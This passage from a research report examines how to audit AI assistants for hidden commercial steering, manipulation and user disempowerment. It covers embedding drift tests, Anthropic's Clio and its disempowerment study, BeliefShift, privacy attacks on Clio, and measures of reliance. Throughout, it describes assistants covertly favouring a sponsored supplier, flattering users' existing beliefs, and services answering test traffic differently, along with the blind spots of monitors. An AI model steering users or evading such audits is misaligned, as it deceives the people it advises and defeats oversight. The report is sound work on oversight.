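5. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the two averages are at least as far apart as in the real data. Below 5%, the auditor concludes that the answers have changed.

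Shuffling within each question matters because answers about abortion differ from answers about school prayer for reasons unrelated to the date.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the changes by editing system prompts. In one experiment, they told models to adopt a religious belief. In another, they told models to believe a particular conspiracy theory and let it influence their answers without mentioning it, then asked only general political questions. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt was unchanged.

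These were strong interventions, however, and the Grok result came from a single edited prompt, tested repeatedly. A small commercial bias would be much harder to find this way. If an assistant switches to a sponsored product in 2% of its answers, the average embedding moves only 2% of the distance between a typical unsponsored answer and a typical sponsored one. An auditor who knows the sponsor would do better to count how often the assistant recommends the sponsor's products.

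The test is also sensitive to things that don't matter. Its original designers found that even typos in a system prompt could produce a detectable shift. So a positive result shows only that the answers differ on average, and doesn't show whether they favor anyone or what caused the difference. Someone still has to read the answers or score their position on the issue. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties, although they think existing methods are too expensive to run often and may miss subtle changes in framing.

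The test also cannot detect steering that began before the first batch of answers, because it compares the assistant only with its own earlier answers. Running the test weekly would require a correction for repeated testing. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem but did not have to solve it, because they simulated only one step in time.

### How much persuasion is normal

An auditor may also want to know whether an assistant is too persuasive, which requires a baseline for ordinary conversation. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tried to provide one in *Spontaneous Persuasion*. They took the ten most popular posts asking for information or advice from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, simple explanations, politics and mental health, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. They then simulated 6,000 conversations, with a language model playing the user in 15 styles,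 such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The five models that gave the advice had ordinary instructions in half of the conversations and were told to be as persuasive as possible in the other half.

Another language model then searched the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies written under ordinary instructions, and in 63.4% of 372 popular comments that people had written on the original Reddit posts.

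The first figure is weak evidence of manipulation. The most common technique, present in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments, was "logical appeal", which includes much of what a good adviser is supposed to do. A detector that finds something in practically every reply can't separate honest assistants from dishonest ones. The Reddit comments are also an imperfect standard of comparison, since other users had voted for them and people give advice differently in a public thread than in a private conversation. The labels were also less certain for the models' replies, where agreement between two human annotators averaged 0.60 across techniques, compared with 0.91 for the Reddit comments (1 is perfect agreement).

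Comparing the two sets of instructions is more useful. Telling the models to persuade raised the share of replies with a logical appeal only from about 69% to 77%, so a logical appeal is very weak evidence of such an instruction. The share that encouraged the user to reflect changed much more, falling from about 21% under ordinary instructions to 3.7%. An auditor who counted these replies in a sample of 100 could detect a persuasion instruction that no single reply would show. But the instruction in this experiment was blunt, and a company that wanted to conceal its purpose could easily tell its assistant to ask a few reflective questions.

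The right baseline also depends on the subject. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, while the simulated user's style made little difference. An auditor comparing a health assistant with a marketing assistant could mistake an effect of the topic for a difference in how hard the assistants push users.

Because the users were simulated, the audit could not show whether any of these techniques changed anyone's mind.

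### What testers cannot see

Every audit that relies on test questions has the same gap, because the questions reveal only what the assistant said, not how it affected people. ChatGPT's habit of stating a personal preference might make people more likely to buy the product it names, or they might ignore it. The audit that recorded the habit had no shoppers to observe. An outside audit can be combined with an experiment on volunteers, as in the bookshop, to measure such effects.

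Testers also tend to look like new customers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for every question to ChatGPT and Gemini, without logging in, so that no earlier conversation could affect the answer. That also excluded anything the assistant might do with months of knowledge about one person. An auditor can create an account with an invented history, but a convincing history takes a long time to build, and the auditor has to guess which details matter. The purchasing manager's assistant might favour Supplier A only after learning that he dislikes late deliveries, and a tester who never complained about a late delivery would get impartial advice.

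Personalisation can also harm people the testers didn't think to imitate. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which language models gave less accurate information and more refusals to users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. An audit conducted only in fluent English would have missed this.

A company could also recognise test traffic and answer it differently. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their requests through changing residential internet connections in the Netherlands, which would make the requests harder to identify as tests. But an auditor who finds nothing wrong can't completely rule out special treatment without seeing the answers that real customers received.

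### Proving bias from a company's records

Regulators can sometimes demand those records, and the European Commission has already used very large ones to establish a bias in search results. The Commission's press release *Antitrust* (27 June 2017) announced a fine of €2,424,495,000 for Google. The Commission had concluded that Google abused its dominance in search by giving its own price-comparison service an illegal advantage over rivals.

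The evidence included 5.2 terabytes of actual search results from around 1.7 billion queries. If the queries were independent, the standard error on a rate of 20% would be about 0.001 percentage points, so chance was not a plausible explanation for why Google's rivals ranked badly. But they could still have ranked badly because they were worse, and more data could not settle whether that was the reason.

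The Commission therefore used several kinds of evidence together. It found that rival services were subject to Google's general ranking algorithms, which contained criteria that pushed them down. Google's own service was exempt from those algorithms and appeared at or near the top of the page. Even the most highly ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four.

The Commission also had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it received. The top result received about 35% of clicks on the general search results and the first result on page two about 1%, but people might simply have preferred the better result. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, which helped to separate the two explanations. The Commission then pointed to certain rival sites whose traffic fell suddenly after they were demoted, by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany,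 which it said other factors could not explain. It also drew on internal documents and sent questionnaires to several hundred companies.

A case against an AI assistant could follow much the same plan, with a count of recommendations, the rules that produced them, an experiment on their influence and a record of what customers did next. Recommendations would be harder to count, because a program can read a search result's position off the page, but an assistant can put two suppliers side by side and favour one through its choice of caveats. The investigation would also have to move faster. The Google decision came more than nine years after the practice began in January 2008. An assistant may change many times in that period, and there will be little left to investigate unless someone has kept its answers and instructions.

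### What the Digital Services Act adds

European regulators will soon have stronger powers over ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service reported at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks from its service and algorithms, such as risks to fundamental rights, elections and users' mental well-being.

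Designation brings duties that include audits and data access for researchers, though the notice mentions neither. Mondaq's legal summary, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, lists yearly independent audits, data access for vetted researchers who study systemic risks, and advertising transparency, with fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover. The European Commission, working with the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, also gains powers to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, where applicable, related systems.

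The annual audit may be less useful for finding steering than it sounds. According to Mondaq, it is meant to verify that the company's risk assessments and countermeasures are adequate. An auditor could approve both without counting how often ChatGPT recommends a sponsor. Researchers' access could be more valuable, because vetted outsiders might get to study data from real use instead of relying on test questions. Commercial steering seems likely to qualify as a subject. The notice doesn't name it, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the systemic risks as including consumer protection in online purchasing.

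It is uncertain how far the duties extend. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision unfolds. An obvious question is whether the duties apply to conversations where ChatGPT doesn't search the web, since the Commission classified it as a search engine because it can search. ChatGPT may or may not search when someone asks for advice about a loan, but the risk of steering is much the same either way.

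These additional duties may not apply to smaller assistants. A specialised purchasing tool with a few thousand corporate customers would have far fewer than 45 million monthly users. If the manager's assistant were such a tool, these rules would give vetted researchers no right to its records, and an outsider who suspected a bias toward Supplier A would still have to rely on test questions.

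## Reading conversation records in bulk

The company that runs an assistant can study real conversations instead of test questions. But a popular service produces far more of them than its staff could read, and users put things in them that they wouldn't want a stranger to see. Some providers therefore have language models read the conversations and show analysts only group summaries and totals. This is a good way to learn how common a kind of conversation is, but a poor way to learn what happens to one person over several months, partly because the privacy protections separate each conversation from the user's other ones.

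### How Clio works

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built the best-documented system of this kind to study its own traffic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An analyst draws a sample of conversations and chooses a question about them, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. A language model answers the question for each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out anything that could identify a person or a small organisation.
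3. A program converts the answers into embeddings and sorts similar ones into groups.
4. The system discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A second model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

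The analyst sees the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, but none of the conversations. If the question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, the system can also count the answers.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, although real conversations are probably messier. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, reading the 61,000 sessions needed to detect a one-point rise in sponsored recommendations among repeat users would cost about $30.

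The system has found patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the size of the group led staff to investigate, and they found and removed a coordinated network. That pattern was in users' requests, though, and a bias in the assistant's advice is harder to find this way.

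Clio would probably group the purchasing manager's hundred requests with thousands of others about comparing suppliers' bids. It treats details that could identify a 15-person business as private, so if Supplier A were a small firm, the second step would remove its name and, with it, the evidence of bias. To find the bias, the provider would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the assistant put a sponsoring firm first, and count the answers. It would still need a baseline to compare that count with. The manager's conversations might not be in the sample, because the published Clio results exclude business customers.

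The minimum group size also hides rare behaviour. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) give 50 conversations as an example minimum in *CLIOPATRA*. Behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 6,000 would appear about 17 times in a sample of 100,000, too few to form a group. In a sample of 1.5 million, it would appear about 250 times. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

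Anthropic has since used the method on larger samples and more personal subjects. For a study of emotional support and companionship, it analysed about 4.46 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025 (Anthropic, *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). Human raters labelled 100 conversations to check the model's work, and agreed with it 84% of the time on the type of conversation and 90% on whether Claude had resisted something the user said or wanted. Several other providers have built similar systems. According to Annamalai and colleagues, in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights.

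### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to measure harmful influence with this method. The researchers analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

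They illustrate the three parts with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest, which is full of endangered species, is degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by subtly pressing them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their position, which they send because they are short of time.

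A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, and conversations in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each of these for all three kinds of distortion, from none to severe. Distortion of actions is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" but stays in charge, moderate if the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

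Anthropic's post about the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Typical severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
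| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates match the paper, where Sharma and colleagues report severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations and each of the other two kinds in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the sample, that is about 1,140 conversations for beliefs, and 710 and 250 for the other two kinds. Potential distortion of actions is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels.

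The check against human judgement was small, with one person grading 50 conversations on seven scales (the three distortions and four risk factors), for 350 ratings in total. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. Errors of one grade can greatly inflate the count of severe cases, because moderate distortion of beliefs is more than five times as common as severe. If Opus marked a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total. Any harmless conversations wrongly marked as severe would add to it further.

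The first filter caused the opposite error by removing conversations it should have kept. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for a distortion or a risk factor. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad view of behaviour and shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

### Where the risk was concentrated

The rate varied much more by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health and about society and culture. (A chart in Anthropic's post gives somewhat higher figures for these personal subjects, including 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, and about 1.2% in business and finance, where the purchasing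 manager's questions belong.

An overall rate is therefore hard to compare between companies or years. If half of the programmers moved to a separate coding tool, the rate would rise by about a quarter, even if every remaining conversation stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues also graded four conditions that they expected to make distortion more likely, which they call amplifying factors:

| Factor | Severe example | Severe rate |
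|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits completely to the assistant's wisdom | 1 in 3,900 |

As each factor became more severe, potential distortion generally became more common, and so did signs that real harm had followed. A provider could therefore use the factors to decide which conversations to examine first. But Opus graded the factors and the distortions from the same text, so the link may be partly circular. A message such as "you know better than me, tell me what to do" could raise the grade for both authority projection and distortion of actions.

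The group descriptions suggest that users typically asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether a partner was abusive or what to write, and that Claude gave them a verdict or a script. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and in most of the groups where it did this, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. This is closer to sycophancy than to manipulation, which requires an aim. The study may also have caught some manipulation, but its scales don't separate the two.

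### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

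The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. High-risk subjects also became more common in the sample, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the rate went up within those subjects too. The researchers used the same grading system for every month, so a change in grading isn't the cause.

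The people who left ratings may have changed, however. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations could make up a growing share of the rated ones even if nobody's behaviour changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems with an assistant. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and their data don't show whether the rate rose in ordinary use. (Users also gave conversations with potential distortion more approval than average, which makes approval a misleading measure of safety.)

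### Potential and harm

All these rates describe the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over patients. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients understand about their own health, which could disempower them, but a good doctor uses this power in their interest. Similarly, if someone asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged, the conversation could count towards the potential distortion of actions even if the message said exactly what they meant.

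The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who expressed regret or acted on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), but none of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because they only include harm that users revealed in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the assistant. Most users who adopted false beliefs didn't express regret.

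A more serious objection is that advice can slowly weaken a person's judgement while looking helpful every time. A conversation gets the lowest grade for reality distortion when the assistant gives accurate information and admits uncertainty. The purchasing manager's assistant could meet that standard in all hundred conversations, and the first filter might remove most of them as routine business. If the manager gradually stopped comparing bids himself, no single transcript would show that he used to do it. Li and colleagues point out that a reply can look supportive and appropriate to a reviewer who can't see the pattern it belongs to.

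Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It also suggests studying disempowerment at the level of the user.

### Counting users and following them

A random sample of conversations shows how often something happens, but not how it is spread among people. If users hand over an important decision in 1% of conversations, everyone may be doing it once in a hundred conversations, or one person in a hundred may be doing it every time. The second is much more worrying, but the total is the same. In Anthropic's study of emotional support, none of the main categories averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. That kept heavy users from dominating the results, but it also meant that almost no one could be followed across several conversations.

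Repeating the sample every month can still miss individual users' growing dependence. Every new user might start by making their own decisions, gradually hand over half of them to the AI within six months, and then leave. If new users arrive at a steady rate, each month's sample will contain the same mix of new and dependent users, so the overall share of decisions handed over will stay flat even as each user becomes more dependent.

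To follow one person, an investigator has to link several records. Suppose the purchasing manager says in March that he prefers Supplier B, the assistant recommends Supplier A because it delivers sooner, and he orders from A. In May he asks only about A. The investigator needs to know what the manager thought before the advice, what the assistant recommended and the reasons it gave, what the manager then bought, and what he said later. The investigator also needs to know what the manager learned elsewhere in the meantime, because a missed delivery by Supplier B in April would have given him a good reason to change his mind.

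These records are often in different places. The provider has the conversations, but the orders are in the firm's purchasing system and the late delivery may appear only in an email. Two colleagues may also share an account, or one person may use several assistants. A provider that links every session by account could still see only part of what influenced a decision.

### What BeliefShift tests

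*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes revision, a change of mind caused by new evidence, from drift, a change caused by the model's repeated nudging. The benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories, each with one user and 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart, totaling 68,160 sessions. The histories are divided equally among health, politics, personal values and product preferences. People wrote 40% of them, and a language model generated the rest.

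In each session, the user either kept the same view, saw new evidence, contradicted an earlier statement, or faced pressure without new evidence. Human annotators then rated the user's position on five to eight questions, each on a scale from −1 to 1, using a log of the evidence that had appeared.

Myakala and colleagues gave seven language models the transcripts and asked them to estimate the user's position after each session. One score, belief revision accuracy, compares the error in the estimate with the size of the user's real change. When GPT-4o saw only the current session, it scored 0.71, so its average error was 29% of the size of the change. With the five most relevant earlier sessions, it scored 0.83, an average error of 17%. The other six models also improved when they had some history, which supports linking sessions. All seven models are old, so newer ones may do better.

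Another score, the evidence sensitivity index, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the share of sessions with pressure but no evidence in which it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.63 when it had earlier sessions. A third score measures how often a model noticed and tried to reconcile contradictions.

The fourth, the drift coherence score, is meant to reward models that hold steady when there is no new evidence, but it doesn't seem to measure that. The published formula is one minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's annotated position. If the user's position doesn't change, the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect score, however far its estimate moves. A model that exactly follows a slight shift in the user's position scores close to zero. Myakala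 and colleagues report that models which track real changes well tend to resist drift badly, but the formula may be causing some of that trade-off.

BeliefShift also claims that its results show current models reinforcing users' beliefs, but the experiment can't establish this, because the users were simulated and the models read conversations that were already complete, so they had no chance to influence anyone. The benchmark does test whether a model can follow a person's changing position through many sessions. A monitor would need the same skill, so the benchmark may be more useful for choosing a monitor than for judging an adviser. Real records would be harder to follow, because they don't come with a log of everything the user has learned.

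### Proposed warning signs

A monitor that could follow users would still have to know what to look for. Li and colleagues propose four candidates:

- The assistant repeatedly endorses the user's view without good reason.
- Its recommendations become narrower over time.
- It keeps using a weakness that it has inferred about the user.
- It carries personal information from one role into an unrelated one.

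The second would be the easiest to count in the manager's case. If the assistant compared four suppliers in January, three in May and one in October, linked records would make the trend obvious. But the trend would look the same if the other three had gone bankrupt and he had asked the assistant to leave them out. The fourth could appear if he mentioned a fear of losing his job while asking for personal advice, and the assistant later used that fear to argue for the "safe" supplier. The assistant would also be carrying information between roles if it remembered his working hours and scheduled a delivery around them, but he would probably welcome that.

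Li and colleagues present these signs as indicators that still need validation, and they don't offer thresholds or error rates. To validate the signs, researchers would need linked histories in which they already knew whether manipulation had taken place, and would have to measure how often each sign appeared with and without manipulation. They could create such histories by giving volunteers assistants with and without a hidden aim for several weeks. Simulated users would be cheaper and could show whether an assistant keeps narrowing its advice. But as Li and colleagues note, simulated trust or dependence is not evidence that real people would develop either.

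### Protecting privacy without hiding escalation

Sharma and colleagues studied single transcripts because privacy restrictions prevented them from linking each user's conversations. These restrictions protect users, since a year of linked conversations reveals much more about someone than a single one does, but they also prevent researchers from seeing gradual escalation.

Anthropic makes an exception for some safety investigations. In those runs, Clio doesn't discard small groups or check the descriptions for private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. So the main obstacles to linking are policy and risk. But the company uses these powers against users who break its rules, and examining people because an assistant might have harmed them is harder to justify without their consent.

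Removing names and publishing only summaries may not protect people completely. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. They planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they got the system to reveal the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked on fewer people when the sample was larger. Outside auditors of Anthropic's pilot couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't rule out this kind of attack.

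They recommend formal guarantees instead. The best-known is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it works well for counts. Suppose a provider compares each user's first and last ten sessions of the year and publishes only the number of users who handed more decisions to the AI in the last ten. One person's history can change that number by at most one. At a common setting, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would hardly matter in a count of several thousand. The provider could then report that escalation was common without exposing anyone.

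This protects what the provider publishes, but the provider still has to keep a year of linked records to produce the count. It could store only a grade for each session and delete the text, but then it couldn't check old sessions for a kind of manipulation discovered later. A file of grades for dependence and vulnerability would also be a psychological profile, which Li and colleagues say a safety system should try to avoid creating. They recommend consent, limited retention and collecting no more than necessary. A study of volunteers would meet those conditions more easily, although people who agree to have a year of conversations analysed may not be typical users.

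The purchasing manager's employer may be in a better position than the provider, because it can tell its buyers that it will keep their questions about suppliers, leave out their personal conversations, and match each recommendation with the order that followed.

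## Measuring trust and reliance

An employer can measure how closely its buyers follow the assistant's advice by matching each recommendation with the order that followed. Biased advice does harm only if people act on it, so it matters if buyers become more willing to accept bad advice, even before anyone knows whether the advice is biased. But people also come to rely on good assistants, with good reason, so an investigator needs to know which advice people accept as well as how much.

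### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and anyone with the right records can observe it. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant and depends on whether its advice deserves to be followed.

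Trust and reliance can differ, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice because it seems the best available option, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular suggestion. The purchasing manager might say in a survey that he is wary of his assistant, then accept 95 of its 100 recommendations because he has no time to read the bids.

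Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a computer program. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the program. The highlighting made people more willing to adopt correct advice, but average trust hardly differed between the groups (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). People who trusted the program more did follow more of its advice, right and wrong, but the associations were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and 0.05), so a trust survey would have been little help in predicting who would accept a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and likewise conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

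### Counting what people do

Investigators can measure reliance in several ways:

- The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that a person follows.
- The override rate is the share that they reject in favour of something else.
- The checking rate is the share for which they look at independent evidence before deciding, for example by opening the rival bids.
- The weight of advice applies when the advice is a number, and measures how far the person moves toward it.

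weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

If the manager expects a part to cost €100, the assistant estimates €140, and he then budgets €130, the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice matches his first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the assistant had said €101 and he had settled on €103, the weight would be 3. Investigators usually do better to exclude such cases.

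The acceptance rate has a different weakness, because it includes decisions the person would have made anyway. Suppose the manager already preferred the recommended supplier in 60 of 100 cases, and the assistant changed his mind in 10 of the other 40. His acceptance rate is 70%, but he switched in only 25% of the cases where he initially disagreed. The second figure, which Raees and Papangelis call the switch fraction, is the better measure of influence.

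The rate at which people check an assistant's recommendations can fall while their decisions stay the same, so it may give the earliest warning. If the assistant is usually right, a manager who stops opening the rival bids could still make good choices for months. Software can record whether he opened a bid, but not whether he read it.

### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

None of these counts shows whether it was wise to accept. Calibrated reliance is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong, so the simplest test compares the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this comparison can't separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. They therefore ask each person for a first judgement, show the advice, and ask for a final decision. They leave out the cases in which the first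 judgement and the advice agreed, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the right advice / cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the right answer / cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone with perfect judgement would score 1 on both measures. Someone who always followed the advice would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1.

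In the hotel experiment, each person judged 16 reviews. The program was normally 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right (relative AI reliance) | 30% | 39% |
| Kept their answer when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 72% | 69% |
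| Switched when the advice was wrong | 28% | 31% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the bottom row, which follows from the one above it because there were only two possible answers, shows that without highlighting, people switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. They seem to have been reluctant to switch in general, rather than able to tell when the advice was wrong. With highlighting, the difference grew to about 8 points, although the rise from 30% to 39% was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). The task was also very hard, since people were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, and guessing would have given 50%.

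Asking for a first judgement can change the result. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues think this may partly explain why so few participants switched. To measure this effect, an employer could ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of orders and compare the acceptance rate on those with the rate on the rest. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest predicting the first judgement from decisions that people made without AI. The manager's old orders could be used for this if his work hasn't changed much since.

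### Rising acceptance with the same accuracy

Suppose a firm's buyers receive 1,000 recommendations in each of two periods, and 800 are right each time.

| | First period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 640 of 800 (80%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
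| Gap between right and wrong | 50 points | 25 points |

The buyers rely on the assistant more, but it has not become more accurate. If the decisions are independent, the fall in the gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the buyers either approve or reject each recommendation, they make 780 right decisions in the first period (640 approvals and 140 rejections) and 820 in the later one, so a firm that looked only at the quality of its decisions might be pleased. In the later period they approve 120 more good recommendations and 80 more bad ones, so the change costs the firm money only if approving a bad recommendation is more than 1.5 times as expensive as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true in purchasing, where rejecting a good bid may mean paying slightly more elsewhere, while accepting a bad one may stop a production line.

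The buyers have also become much easier to steer. If the 200 wrong recommendations had all favoured an inferior supplier, that supplier would have won 60 orders in the first period and 140 in the later one. The pattern therefore warrants investigation even if overall results have improved.

The figures are consistent with buyers who can tell good advice from bad as well as before but have become less demanding. Suppose each recommendation gives a buyer some impression of its quality, right ones look better on average, and the buyer accepts everything above a threshold. In the standard version of this model, the impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of equal width. Buyers who only lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of recommendations would then show a gap of about 31 points. The further fall to 25 could be chance.

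Several innocent causes could have this effect. One is habit, which researchers call complacency or automation bias. Checking takes effort, and buyers have little reason to keep checking an assistant that is right four times in five. People seem to weigh that effort against the stakes. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when a mistake would matter a lot, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they were judging the mood of a tweet.

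Time pressure could produce the same figures if the firm cut staff and left each buyer with half as long per order. Harder cases could too. If the later orders involved unfamiliar parts, buyers would have less basis for disagreeing, even if the assistant's accuracy stayed at 80%. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely on AI more as tasks become more complex.

An investigator can look for signs of each cause. If time pressure is responsible, acceptance of wrong advice should fall in quiet weeks. If habit is responsible, acceptance should be lower among new buyers and on expensive orders. If the cases have become harder, the change should mostly disappear when the investigator compares orders for the same kinds of parts. All of these causes would probably raise acceptance of wrong advice whichever supplier it favoured, so a rise mainly when the wrong advice favoured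 Supplier A would be more suspicious. Even then, the buyers might be readier to believe good things about Supplier A because they know its name.

### When nobody knows which advice was right

The example assumes that the firm knows which recommendations were right. In practice, a part may take months to fail. To compare two periods fairly, an investigator should track every order for the same length of time, for example by counting only failures in the first 90 days. Otherwise the newer recommendations will look better because their failures haven't happened yet.

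Seeded test cases avoid the wait. The investigator adds invented cases with known answers to the buyers' normal work and makes the assistant's advice wrong in some of them, much as Schemmer and colleagues did in the laboratory. At the error rates used earlier, the investigator would need about 154 wrong recommendations in each period to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in how often buyers accept them. A large purchasing department could spread these over many buyers, but one manager could hardly fail to notice so many.

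The firm would have to intercept the orders before they reached a supplier, and should tell its buyers that tests take place, which may make them more careful. The tests may also be easier than real cases. A buyer who spots an invented bid with an absurd price may still accept a slightly inferior bid that comes with a plausible reason, which is the kind a biased assistant would recommend.

Alternatively, a second buyer can judge a sample of the real bids without seeing the assistant's recommendation or the first buyer's choice. Otherwise, the assistant might persuade both buyers. Imperfect second opinions can still reveal a decline. If they correctly show whether a recommendation was right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the first buyers' choices, the measured gap in the example would fall from 33 points to 17 instead of from 50 to 25. Both figures are too low, but the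 gap still roughly halves. However, if both buyers tend to overrate the same famous brand, the second opinion will hide some of the wrong advice that the first buyer accepted.

These methods work only where there is a right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed most of the measures on tasks with a fixed correct answer, and that text from generative AI often has none. For a question such as which novel to read, an investigator can still measure how often people accept the AI's recommendation but can't say whether they were right to accept it.

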